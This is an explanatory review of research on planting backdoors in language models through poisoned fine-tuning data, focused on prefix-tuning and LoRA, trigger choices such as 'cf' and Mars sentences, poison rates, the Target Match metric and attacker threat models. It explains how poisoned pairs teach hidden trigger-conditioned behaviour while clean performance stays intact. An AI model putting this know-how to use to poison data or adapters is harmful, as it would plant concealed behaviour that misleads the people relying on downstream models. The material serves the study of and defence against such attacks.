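# Backdoors from poisoned data in parameter-efficient fine-tuning of text-generating language models

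## Parameter-efficient fine-tuning and how poisoned data plants a backdoor

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word or a sentence. On every other input, the model works as its users expect. Attackers commonly plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means slipping doctored examples into the model's training data. The method is older than today's text generators. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trace it in deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment with image classifiers, where the attacker digitally placed stickers on stop signs in the training pictures to cause chosen misclassifications.

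Work on text-generating models lagged behind. In December 2023, the abstract of *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones* (2023) still called the implications of poisoning for text generation poorly understood. In *Turning Generative Models Degenerate*, Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues (2024) tested poisoning on two tasks, summarising a text and continuing one. They used T5-small, which has about 60 million parameters, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Both were tiny by 2024 standards. Their attack takes place during fine-tuning, when a user adapts a finished model to a task. It targets parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the model's original parameters unchanged.

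### What fine-tuning maximises

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying these next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

To generate text, the software picks a token from the distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

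T5-small is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder is a stack of layers that processes the whole input, and each input position can attend to every other. Its decoder is a second stack that generates the output token by token. GPT-2 is a decoder-only model, with a single stack that processes input and output as one sequence in which no position can attend to later ones.

Pre-training sets the model's weights, written $\theta$, on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues from there on a much smaller set $Z$ of pairs $(x, y)$, for instance articles and their summaries. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights to maximise

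$$\max_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in Z}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

For each pair, this objective adds up the log-probability of every token of the reference output, given the input and the reference tokens before it. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, one batch of examples at a time, to raise this sum. The objective doesn't depend on whether $y$ is a sensible answer to $x$, so training makes any text in the output column more likely after its paired input.

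### Training a small set of added parameters

Full fine-tuning produces a new full-size model for every task. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, each new model takes up another 350 GB. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) keeps $\theta$ frozen and trains a small set of extra parameters $\phi$, typically 1% of the model's size or less, according to Jiang and colleagues. Hugging Face's guide *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods* notes that PEFT uses less memory and often less compute, but may not match the performance of full fine-tuning because fewer trainable parameters are less expressive.

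The Jiang experiments use prefix-tuning, which Li and Liang designed for text generation and presented in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021). They started from ordinary prompting. Text placed in front of an input changes what a model writes, so they reasoned that training might find something better than words to put there.

All these models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, an attention step computes a query vector for every position and compares it with key vectors from the positions it can access. The output is an average of the value vectors from those positions, weighted by how well each key matches the query. Prefix-tuning adds $m$ extra positions, called virtual tokens, before the input. They don't correspond to real words, and their keys and values at every layer are trainable parameters.

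1. Freeze $\theta$ and create the prefix parameters $\phi$, one row for each virtual token.
2. Run a training example through the model, with the real tokens attending to the prefix as well as to one another.
3. Compute the log-probability of the reference output and send the gradient back through the frozen layers.
4. Update $\phi$ only, and repeat.

The objective is the one above with a different set of variables:

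$$\max_{\phi}\sum_{(x,y)\in Z}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_{\theta,\phi}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

After training, the user saves $\phi$ and loads it alongside the unchanged model. Li and Liang found that updating the prefix directly was unstable, so during training they generated it from a smaller matrix through an auxiliary neural network, which they then discarded. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the corresponding option is off by default, in which case the trained parameters are just those in the prefix.

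In prefix tuning, each virtual token adds a trainable key and value to every layer. The tensor shapes in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) show that the key and the value are each as wide as the model across all attention heads, so one virtual token has 2 × layers × width parameters. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and a width of 768 in Hugging Face's default configuration, so each virtual token has 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 parameters, and a prefix of fifty has 921,600. That is about 0.7% of the 124 million parameters listed for the whole model in Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card.

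Li and Liang found that prefix-tuning with 0.1% of the parameters matched full fine-tuning at turning data tables into sentences and came slightly behind it at summarising news. Adding virtual tokens improved performance up to about 10 for the tables and 200 for the summaries. Beyond that, test performance dipped while the training loss kept falling, which they interpreted as overfitting. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) also found that prefix-tuning was hard to optimise and that its performance did not rise steadily with the number of parameters. Honest users therefore have reason to vary the number of virtual tokens, and their choices will leave an attacker with different amounts of capacity for planting a backdoor.

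Prompt-tuning simplifies prefix-tuning. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained vectors only at the input layer and let the frozen model compute everything above. The number of trained parameters is the prompt length times the embedding width, so five tokens on the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL require 20,480 parameters. On the smallest GPT-2, each token would require 768, a twenty-fourth as many as a prefix token. Training only the input layer reduces output quality in smaller models. When Li and Liang restricted prefix-tuning in this way, BLEU, a score for word overlap with a reference text, fell from 69.7 to at best 62.2 on restaurant descriptions. Lester and colleagues found that the gap between prompt-tuning and full fine-tuning shrank as models grew and disappeared at 11 billion parameters.

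LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds no positions at all. It works on the weight matrices. For a frozen matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, Hu and colleagues train two thin matrices, $B$ ($d \times r$) and $A$ ($r \times k$), and add their product:

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

Here $x$ is the input to the matrix, $h$ is its output and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins. The method is based on the hypothesis that the change a task requires has low rank even when the matrix is large. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was sometimes enough.

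A rank-$r$ update to a $d \times k$ matrix has $r(d+k)$ parameters instead of $dk$ (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). In the smallest GPT-2, a rank-8 update to one 768 × 768 attention matrix has 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288 parameters, while the matrix itself has 589,824. Adapting the query and value matrices in all 12 layers takes 24 such updates, or 294,912 parameters. This is about 0.24% of the model and the same number of parameters as a prefix of 16 virtual tokens.

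*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) compares prefix-tuning with adapters, an older PEFT method that inserts small trainable layers into the model. It finds that the number of prefix vectors has much the same role as the width of an adapter's bottleneck. Both limit the rank of the change that the added parameters can make to the model's internal vectors. LoRA's rank similarly limits the change to a weight matrix, so it is reasonable to consider experiments on virtual tokens and experiments on LoRA rank together, though equal parameter counts do not guarantee equal behaviour.

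### One clean pair and one poisoned pair

Backdoor attacks are one kind of data poisoning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them from untargeted attacks, which degrade a model's overall performance, and from targeted attacks, which aim to cause particular errors. A backdoor attacker wants the model to keep working well, since nobody deploys a visibly broken model.

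The attacker chooses a trigger and a target output, which is the text the model should write when the trigger is present. The target may be the correct output with every number changed to zero or with an insult added, or it may be unrelated text. Jiang and colleagues mostly chose unrelated text, which makes the effect easy to detect. Their example starts from xsum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries.

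| | Input | Output in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pair | A news article about Prison Link Cymru and ex-offenders who sleep rough | A one-sentence summary: a charity sees a "chronic" need for housing for prison leavers in Wales |
| Poisoned pair | "Mars is the fourth planet and the furthest terrestrial planet from the Sun", then the same article | A passage on tumour lysis syndrome, a medical condition, and the metabolic disorders that go with it |

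With $N$ clean pairs and $P$ poisoned ones, the poison percentage is $P/(N+P)$. Adding 500 poisoned pairs to 9,500 clean ones gives 5%.

The victim now fine-tunes on everything together, and the objective splits into two sums over the same trainable parameters:

$$\sum_{\text{clean}}\log p_{\theta,\phi}(y\mid x)\;+\;\sum_{\text{poisoned}}\log p_{\theta,\phi}(y_p\mid x_p)$$

These sums need not conflict, because they concern different inputs. If the trigger had no effect on the model's computation and 5% of the pairs were poisoned, the model could do no better than to begin the medical passage 5% of the time on every article, with or without the Mars sentence. It would then lose about 0.2 nats of log-likelihood per example ($0.95\ln\frac{1}{0.95}+0.05\ln\frac{1}{0.05}$) compared with a model that always chose the right kind of output. A model can avoid this loss by giving the passage a probability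 near 1 when the Mars sentence is present and near 0 when it is absent. Training therefore favours any change in $\phi$ that makes the output depend on the trigger in this way. The model needs no separate instruction to hide the behaviour, because training on the clean pairs already penalises the medical passage when the trigger is missing.

A few hundred poisoned examples can also affect training more than their share of the data suggests. The gradient on the score of the correct next token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives that token. Before fine-tuning, the model gives almost no probability to a medical term at the start of a summary about Welsh housing, so the poisoned pairs begin with gradients near their maximum. If all 500 poisoned pairs have the same target output, they all train the model towards the same few dozen tokens, while the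 clean summaries differ from one another.

It may seem odd that a fixed prefix could produce two such different behaviours. The prefix is fixed, but its influence varies with the input. *Towards a Unified View* shows that attention with a prefix amounts to a blend, at each position, of the original attention output $h$ and a contribution $\Delta h$ from the prefix:

$$h' = (1-\lambda)\,h+\lambda\,\Delta h$$

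The share $\lambda$ is the fraction of attention that falls on the virtual tokens. It depends on the query at that position, which depends on the surrounding text, including any trigger. LoRA's effect can also depend on the trigger. The matrix $A$ measures its input along $r$ directions, and if the input has no component along one of them, the matching column of $B$ adds nothing to the output. In principle, training could reserve one direction for the trigger, but real adapters may not separate the trigger from other features this cleanly.

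All of this describes where the optimum lies, but gradient descent may not reach it with so few parameters. Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the danger to the capacity of deep networks, which can memorise poisoned samples without much loss on benign ones, but that point concerns training the whole network. A prefix has under 1% of the network's parameters and has to store both the task and the backdoor. However, the frozen weights already provide most of the ability to recognise a sentence and write fluent text, so the prefix may have little left to add. Only experiments can show whether a prefix can learn the backdoor, and for which triggers.

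### Measuring success and stealth

For classifiers, attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's label, and clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that get the correct label. If a poisoned sentiment classifier labels 190 of 200 triggered negative reviews as positive and still labels 92% of ordinary reviews correctly, its attack success rate is 95% and its clean accuracy is 92%. Clean accuracy is informative only when compared with the accuracy of a model trained on clean data alone.

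Generated text has no fixed list of labels, so "right" and "wrong" come in degrees. Fendley and colleagues keep the idea of a success rate and replace the yes-or-no test with a function $F$ that scores each output between 0 and 1:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}F\big(y,\,M(x)\big)$$

$D_p$ is the set of triggered test inputs, and $M(x)$ is the poisoned model's output. An average of 0.5 may mean that half of the outputs contain everything the attacker wanted, or that each contains half of it. For $F$, Jiang and colleagues count chosen phrases from the target output, a measure they call Target Match.

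Researchers use two older measures for the quality of ordinary output. ROUGE compares a generated summary with a reference by counting the words they share. Take the reference "a charity wants more housing for prison leavers" and the output "a charity wants cheaper housing". Four of the output's five words appear in the reference, so precision is 0.8. Those four are half of the reference's eight words, so recall is 0.5. The usual ROUGE-1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.62. ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Good systems score well below 1. On XSum, Li and Liang report a ROUGE-1 of 45.14 (on a scale of 100) for full fine-tuning and 43.80 for their larger prefix.

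Perplexity suits tasks with no single correct output, such as continuing a text. It measures how well the model predicts a given text of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 30 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, but scores can be compared only within the same dataset. The smallest GPT-2, without any fine-tuning, has a perplexity of 29.41 on WikiText2, a standard set of Wikipedia text, and 65.85 on PTB, another benchmark.

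An attacker wants the poisoned model's ROUGE and perplexity on clean inputs to stay close to those of an unpoisoned model. This is one part of stealth, which here means how little the model's behaviour without the trigger reveals the backdoor. Fendley and colleagues point out that some papers use "stealthiness" for poisoned examples that are hard to spot in the data, and others for attacks that need to poison only a small fraction of it. An attack can be stealthy in one sense but not another. For example, the Mars sentence may leave clean summaries unaffected and still be noticed by anyone who opens the training file.

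### Who controls what

How much such an experiment says about real risk depends on which part of the process the attacker controls.

A supplier of training data controls only the poisoned examples. Zhao and colleagues write that these can reach the victim through open datasets, web pages that others scrape, and commercial data vendors. Both Jiang studies assume this kind of attacker, and in the 2024 paper the attacker has no access to the model's parameters and no control over or knowledge of the fine-tuning. The victim therefore chooses the number of virtual tokens, so if an attack works only at some settings, the supplier cannot ensure that the victim uses one of them. Experiments on poisoned instruction data, where the training pairs are requests and answers, also fit this case. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) needed as few as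 100 poisoned examples to make models consistently treat chosen phrases as negative, or produce degenerate outputs, across hundreds of tasks outside the training data.

A publisher of adapters runs the whole training process and releases the result. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning when the attacker also tampers with the training procedure, for example by changing the loss function. The publisher can do everything a data supplier can, and can also set the rank, the number of virtual tokens and the poison percentage, and discard failed attempts before releasing one that works. Experiments that vary LoRA rank and the number of poisoned examples are also relevant to data suppliers, but only the publisher can choose the combination. The victim cannot inspect the training data. The adapter file is small. Hu and colleagues' adapter for GPT-3 took 35 MB, against 350 GB for the model,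 and Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* recommends adapters as convenient to share, store and load. Researchers who test ways to detect or repair a downloaded adapter assume this kind of attacker.

A publisher of base models controls $\theta$ before the victim does any fine-tuning. PEFT helps a malicious publisher because freezing the original weights also preserves anything planted in them. The backdoor may still stop working if the new adapter changes the model's behaviour enough, and experiments on backdoored base models measure how often that happens. In practice, the distinction between the two kinds of publisher can disappear, because LoRA lets anyone compute $W_0+BA$ once and store the sum, which Hu and colleagues recommend for speed. A model released in that form has no separate adapter to examine.

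## A one-word trigger that works on classifiers and fails on a prefix-tuned summariser

Early attacks on language models often used the two letters "cf" as a trigger. A good trigger is very rare in ordinary text, because a common word would set off the backdoor by accident and expose it. "cf" is rare enough, and it can be inserted into any sentence. It had worked very well against classifiers before anyone tried it on a prefix-tuned summariser.

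### "cf" in classifiers

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, planted backdoors in a pre-trained model's weights before the victim fine-tuned it as a classifier. Their full method, RIPPLES, modifies the training loss to make the victim's fine-tuning less likely to undo the backdoor, and uses "embedding surgery" to overwrite the model's vectors for the trigger words. Surgery combined with ordinary data poisoning did worse than the full method, so controlling the training loss helped the attacker. The attack also worked with real words. With company names as triggers, the poisoned model associated those companies with positive sentiment.

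Du, Zhao and colleagues, in *PPT* (2022), took "cf" from that work but moved the backdoor from the model's weights to a soft prompt, the short run of input vectors that prompt-tuning trains. They froze the base sizes of T5 and the encoder models BERT and RoBERTa, and trained only 20 vectors. To classify a text, the model fills the gap in "[text] is ..." with a word such as "great" or "terrible", and a lookup table turns that word into a label. The attackers added poisoned examples equal to 10% of the clean data, each starting with "cf" and given the label they wanted.

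Across eight datasets and three models, at least 99.19% of triggered texts got the attacker's label. With clean prompts, "cf" had little effect on most of the datasets. Accuracy on untriggered text stayed within about a point of the clean prompt's on the six datasets that classify a single text. T5 lost accuracy on two tasks that compare a pair of sentences. On one of them, QNLI, its accuracy fell from 92.53% to 81.36%, a drop that a victim could notice. Four other rare words also worked as triggers on short film-review sentences, and the trigger's position in the text made no difference to the attack.

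In this scenario the attacker trains the prompt and uploads it for others to load. But the training was ordinary supervised learning on mixed data, so someone who only supplied the data could get the same result if the victim chose similar settings.

Prompt-tuned classifiers were harder to attack when training data was scarce. *BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested four existing attacks, including RIPPLES, on a customer-review dataset with only 32 training samples. Raising the number of poisoned samples from two to ten increased attack success but sharply reduced clean accuracy. Ten samples are a large share of such a small set, so the poison interferes with the task. The paper's remedy was to generate candidate triggers and optimise the choice for the task, which a fixed string like "cf" doesn't allow.

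### The first attacks on generated text

A classifier's backdoor has to change one label, but in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wanted GPT-2 to write something toxic whenever a prompt contained certain ordinary words. They took passages of five to nine sentences from the web. In 2.5% of the data, they inserted a sentence containing the trigger words and, one to three sentences later, an insult. A separate model wrote the trigger sentences to be fluent and fit the passage. In one example, a prompt about eye damage after a solar eclipse continues with a sentence containing "frozen" and "forest", and GPT-2's reply opens with abuse.

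This attacker needs a sample of data like the victim's and must be able to retrain all of GPT-2's weights and publish the result. The victim then fine-tunes the published model on clean text. After full fine-tuning, 74 to 80% of responses to triggered prompts contained toxic language, compared with about 0.5% for clean prompts. When the victim tuned only part of the system, the rate on triggered prompts was 94 to 97%. A classifier scored the responses, and human raters who checked 40 of them largely agreed with it.

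Zhang and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who doesn't modify GPT-2 and only poisons the victim's fine-tuning data, at the same 2.5% rate. Under full fine-tuning, 60 to 73% of responses to triggered inputs were still toxic. About 5% of responses to clean inputs were also toxic, roughly ten times the rate for the published model.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of trigger designs is the closest this early work comes to a "cf" test. In the version where the attacker publishes the model, a single noun inserted at random into the prompt produced toxic text 47% of the time after full fine-tuning, so one word could set off a backdoor in open-ended text. The same kind of trigger inside a complete sentence reached 74%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sentence amplifies the pattern.

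Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, assumed an attacker who can only add training examples. They fine-tuned a language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it write negative text after the words "Apple iPhone". Poisoned examples that simply insulted the iPhone had no effect until there were at least 50. On a sentiment classifier, 50 examples containing the trigger phrase were enough for a 100% success rate. They conclude that generated text is harder to control than a classifier's label.

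The more unusual part of their attack hides the trigger from anyone who searches the data for it. An algorithm starts with insults about the iPhone and replaces tokens one at a time until none of the trigger phrase remains. It uses gradients to choose replacements that should still teach the model to associate the phrase with negative text. One resulting example complains about a phone called "George Billboard". With 150 of these examples in the training data, the researchers read 100 of the model's continuations of "Apple iPhone" and judged nearly 20% to be negative. The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights, but must train several stand-in models and guess the victim's architecture.

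According to *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones*, another attack, by Sun and colleagues (2022), made translation and dialogue models produce abusive sentences. It also used full fine-tuning. Jiang's team tried some of that attack's techniques on other tasks and found that they did not work. As far as the team knew, no one had attacked a text generator through prefix-tuning.

### "cf" at the head of a bill

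In 2023, the team tested a one-word trigger on T5-small using billsum, a set of US congressional bills with summaries. In 10% of the training pairs, they put "cf" in front of the bill and replaced the summary with the passage on tumour lysis syndrome. They then trained the model once with full fine-tuning and once with prefix-tuning.

With full fine-tuning, the attack succeeded completely. On triggered test bills, ROUGE-1 and the other ROUGE scores between the model's output and the medical passage were all 1.0. Poisoning didn't lower the score for clean summaries, which was 0.5496, compared with 0.5464 for an unpoisoned model.

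Under prefix-tuning, the poisoned model scored 0.1242 against the medical passage. This overstates the effect, because an unpoisoned prefix-tuned model scores 0.0921 just by using words like "and" and "to". On ROUGE-2, where the baseline is near zero, the poisoned model scored 0.0331. It would get about these two scores if it wrote the whole passage for some 3% of triggered bills and an ordinary summary for the rest. Its clean summaries were also worse (0.4418, against 0.4903 without poison).

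The prefix could hold a backdoor when the trigger was longer. With three sentences about Mars instead of "cf", and the same 10% poisoning rate, prefix-tuning reached 0.9973. The "cf" comparison comes from an appendix and has only one figure per setting, whereas the study gives the spread over three runs for its main results.

Jiang and colleagues tested "cf" again in 2024, with 5% poison and prefixes of 20 to 80 virtual tokens. This time they measured Target Match, counting the passage's medical terms. On billsum, success with "cf" was around zero at every prefix length. They report the same for the Wikipedia dataset, wikitext, but cite the graphs for billsum and xsum, the two summarisation datasets, so it isn't clear whether the second dataset with near-zero success was wikitext or xsum. On the remaining datasets, "cf" did much worse than the Mars trigger.

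The one-word trigger also affected the summaries of clean bills. With more than 40 virtual tokens, Target Match on these bills rose above 10%, equivalent to one in ten receiving the full medical passage. The Mars trigger left this figure close to zero. Only 5% of the training pairs contained the passage, so the score was higher than if the model had simply reproduced the passage as often as it appeared in training.

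Jiang and colleagues suggest that "cf" can confuse the model about which inputs contain the trigger. That would explain the leak, but the medical terms should then appear about equally often with and without "cf", and here they appeared more often without it. Perhaps "around zero" is a loose reading of a graph. Either way, a victim who tried the model on a handful of bills would have a fair chance of seeing "tumour lysis syndrome" in a summary.

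### Why the prefix may miss it

The results with one-word triggers, and the Mars result for comparison, rule out the simple version of each of three explanations for the failure: the bills are long, the output is open-ended, and a prefix has few parameters.

| Work | Task and model | What training changed | Trigger | Result on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Classification; BERT, RoBERTa, T5 (base) | Soft prompt of 20 vectors | "cf" | Over 99% get the attacker's label |
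| Zhang and colleagues | Completion; GPT-2 | All weights | One noun, placed at random | 47% toxic |
| *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones* | Summarisation; T5-small | All weights | "cf" | ROUGE-1 of 1.0 with the target |
| *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones* | Summarisation; T5-small | Prefix | "cf" | ROUGE-1 of 0.12 |
| *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones* | Summarisation; T5-small | Prefix | Mars sentences | ROUGE-1 of 0.997 |

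Jiang and colleagues favour input length as the explanation, though they offer it as a reason for trying longer triggers, not as a finding. The Mars trigger for billsum is about 50 words long and averages 3.99% of the length of a bill, so a lone "cf" is about 0.08%. Such a small share could plausibly explain the failure, but "cf" worked every time on the fully fine-tuned model with the same bills. It also worked more than 99% of the time with soft prompts on IMDB film reviews, which often run to a couple of hundred words.

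The trigger "cf" also did poorly on short inputs. One of the completion datasets, aeslc, consists of office emails, and the 2023 study kept only the first 128 tokens of each. The Mars trigger for this dataset was just three words, "Mars fourth planet", but it still did far better than "cf" in the 2024 experiments.

Open-ended output can't account for the failure on billsum, because the attacker's target is the same passage every time. Once the model has written the first few tokens of "Tumor lysis syndrome", they help it predict the rest, so the trigger mainly has to influence how the output begins. The prefix also produced the passage almost perfectly when the trigger was about Mars. Open-endedness may well matter for attacks like the one on the iPhone, where the model has to be negative in many different ways.

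The number of trained parameters does not seem to explain the difference, even though full fine-tuning succeeded where the prefix failed. Du and colleagues' prompts carried a "cf" backdoor without trouble using 20 vectors of 768 numbers each in base-size models, or 15,360 parameters. T5-small has six layers in each stack and a width of 512, so the formula for prefix-tuning gives 2 × 6 × 512 = 6,144 parameters per virtual token. The shortest prefix in the 2024 experiments had 20 virtual tokens and therefore 122,880 parameters, eight times as many as the prompt. Increasing the length to 80 virtual tokens quadrupled that number but did not bring the attack on billsum any closer to success.

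The remaining hypothesis combines the limits of prefix-tuning with the length of the text. Full fine-tuning can change how the model represents "cf" and how strongly later layers respond to it. A prefix can change neither, so it can react to "cf" only to the extent that the frozen layers already carry a signal from the word to the positions where the summary is generated. That signal may be strong enough in a short review, or for a single label, but too weak for the prefix to use in a bill of a thousand words or more. This would fit the success of the Mars sentences and a later result in the same study, where a long string of repeated "cf"s worked about as well as Mars on both summarisation datasets.

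Differences in model size or optimisation could also explain why "cf" failed. Du and colleagues used larger models than T5-small and a learning rate of 0.3, while the Jiang experiments used 0.01. Prefix-tuning is known to be hard to optimise, so another learning rate might have made the trigger work. A cleaner test would keep T5-small, the bills and the prefix, but have the model produce a one-word label instead of a summary. If "cf" still failed, the cause would be the frozen model's handling of long inputs or the optimisation, and the difference between classifying and generating would matter little.

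## Poisoning a summariser and a text completer with 1 to 10 per cent of the data

The Mars sentences were only a comparison in the "cf" test, but they are the trigger in the main experiment of *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones*. Jiang's team presented the paper at a NeurIPS workshop on backdoors in 2023. The experiment combines four datasets with two tuning methods and three poison percentages. According to the abstract, an attacker can poison a model with "as little as 1%" of the fine-tuning data. The detailed tables support this for three of the eight combinations of dataset and tuning method when the trigger is at the front of the input.

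### Data, triggers and training

The attacker supplies only part of the training data and doesn't have the rest. The attack takes almost no computing. Zhang and colleagues needed a second language model to write their trigger sentences, but here the attacker copies sentences about Mars from Wikipedia into the inputs.

Every poisoned example has the same target output, the passage on tumour lysis syndrome. The 41-word passage contains 12 medical terms, including "tumor lysis syndrome" and "metabolic disorders". Such terms rarely appear in bills, news reports or office emails, so a model that writes them has almost certainly learned them from the poisoned examples.

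| Dataset | Task | Model | Training / test examples | Trigger | Virtual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| billsum | Summarise a US congressional bill | T5-small | 18,949 / 3,269 | Three sentences about Mars, some 50 words | 50 |
| xsum | Summarise a news article in one sentence | T5-small | 56,670 / 11,334 | "Mars is the fourth planet from the Sun" | 50 |
| wikitext-2 | Continue a 512-token block of Wikipedia text | GPT-2 | 9,321 / 1,102 | "Mars is the fourth planet and the furthest terrestrial planet from the Sun" | 20 |
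| aeslc | Continue the first 128 tokens of an Enron employee's email | GPT-2 | 5,884 / 810 | "Mars fourth planet" | 50 |

The triggers differ in length because the team wanted them to take up a similar share of the input within each task. The trigger length ratio $R$ is the trigger's length divided by the input's, averaged over the training set. It is about 4% on the two summarisation datasets and 6% on the two completion datasets. An attacker without the full dataset couldn't calculate this average. In their 2024 paper, Jiang and colleagues instead calculate the ratio from the attacker's own subset of examples.

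The team trained every model for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.01 for prefix-tuning and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. They tested several prefix lengths on unpoisoned models and chose one beyond which quality barely improved. On xsum, lengthening the prefix from 30 to 50 virtual tokens raised ROUGE-1 from 0.18 to 0.27, and another 50 added only 0.003.

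The aim was for the prefix to match full fine-tuning. It came close on the completion tasks but not on summarisation, where it scored 0.27 on xsum and 0.50 on billsum, against 0.33 and 0.55 for full fine-tuning. The summarisation results therefore compare models that differ in quality as well as in training method.

### Target Match

To measure success, the team count how many of the 12 medical terms appear in each output. For a set of test inputs $D$, a set of target phrases $T$ and a model $M$,

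$$\text{Target Match}(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\mathbb{1}\{t\text{ appears in }M(x)\}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the phrase is in the output and 0 if it isn't. An output with 9 of the 12 phrases scores 0.75. If a second output has none of them, the average for the two is 0.375. The team calculate the score separately on triggered inputs, where the attacker wants it near 1, and on clean inputs, where the attacker wants it near 0.

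The average doesn't show whether the outputs contain the whole passage or only part of it. For the summarisation datasets, the study also reports the share of triggered inputs for which the output has a ROUGE-1 score above 0.8 against the medical passage. This share almost always agrees with the average to within 0.002, so the model nearly always writes either the whole passage or none of it. A Target Match of 0.83 therefore means that about 83% of triggered bills got the medical text.

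Jiang and colleagues constructed examples to show that ROUGE alone, which measures how closely the output resembles the attacker's target, can make a failed attack look successful. Suppose the attacker wants each summary to begin with "The following news is fake:". The correct summary of the article about Welsh prison leavers has 17 words, so the target has 22. If the attack fails and the model writes the ordinary summary, all 17 of its words appear in the target. Precision is 1 and recall is 17/22, so ROUGE-1 is 0.87, whereas Target Match, with the five added words as its only phrase, is 0.

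A high ROUGE-1 score can also hide a backdoor that activates without its trigger. If the model adds the warning to the summary of a clean article, its ROUGE-1 against the correct summary is also 0.87, so it looks like a good summariser, but its Target Match on clean inputs is 1.

In text completion, ROUGE has the opposite problem and makes a successful attack look like a failure. One constructed example is an email that breaks off at "the account balance shall". The model finishes the sentence correctly in 24 words and then adds the attacker's 8-word target. Recall is 1, but precision is 0.25 because only 8 of the 32 words belong to the target. ROUGE-1 is therefore 0.4, while Target Match is 1.

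The gap is even larger in the real outputs. On wikitext with 5% poison, prefix-tuning has a ROUGE-1 of 0.21 against the medical passage and a Target Match of 0.98. A 41-word passage inside an output of about 350 words would give this ROUGE score. The team attributes the low score to the model first finishing the sentence it was given, but a completion by a poisoned GPT-2, printed in the 2024 paper, suggests repetition as another cause. The input email stops in the middle of the word "Restricted". Without the trigger, the model completes the word, adds "Stock" and stops. With the trigger, it leaves the word unfinished and goes straight to the medical passage, then repeats the second sentence until the output breaks off.

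Target Match checks only for the listed phrases, so it gives the same score to the passage on its own and the passage followed by 300 words of nonsense. It also can't measure the success of an attack like the one on the iPhone, where the attacker wanted negative text in any wording. For a fixed target, though, a simple search for the text is hard to improve on. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (Chen, Cheng and Huang, 2023) had already used a cruder version, which counted an attack as successful if the output contained the chosen word or sentence.

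### How far 1% goes

With the trigger at the front of the input, Target Match on triggered inputs was as follows.

| Dataset | Poison percentage | Poisoned examples (approx.) | Prefix-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| billsum | 1% | 190 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| | 5% | 950 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 10% | 1,900 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| xsum | 1% | 570 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | 5% | 2,800 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 10% | 5,700 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
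| wikitext-2 | 1% | 93 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| | 5% | 470 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| | 10% | 930 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| aeslc | 1% | 59 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| | 5% | 290 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| | 10% | 590 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Backdooring the prefix on billsum took far less than the 10% of poisoned data used in the "cf" test. Although the prefix has only 307,200 parameters, about 0.5% of T5-small, some 190 poisoned bills made the model write the medical passage almost every time. The spread over three runs was 0.005.

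On xsum, the same method failed, with a Target Match of 0.0001. The poison percentage, trigger length ratio and number of virtual tokens were the same or nearly the same, and there were three times as many poisoned examples. The poisoned articles were adequate for teaching the backdoor, because full fine-tuning with the same proportion of poison scored 0.9991. With 5% poison, the prefix also learned the backdoor almost perfectly, so the change happened somewhere between 570 and 2,800 poisoned articles.

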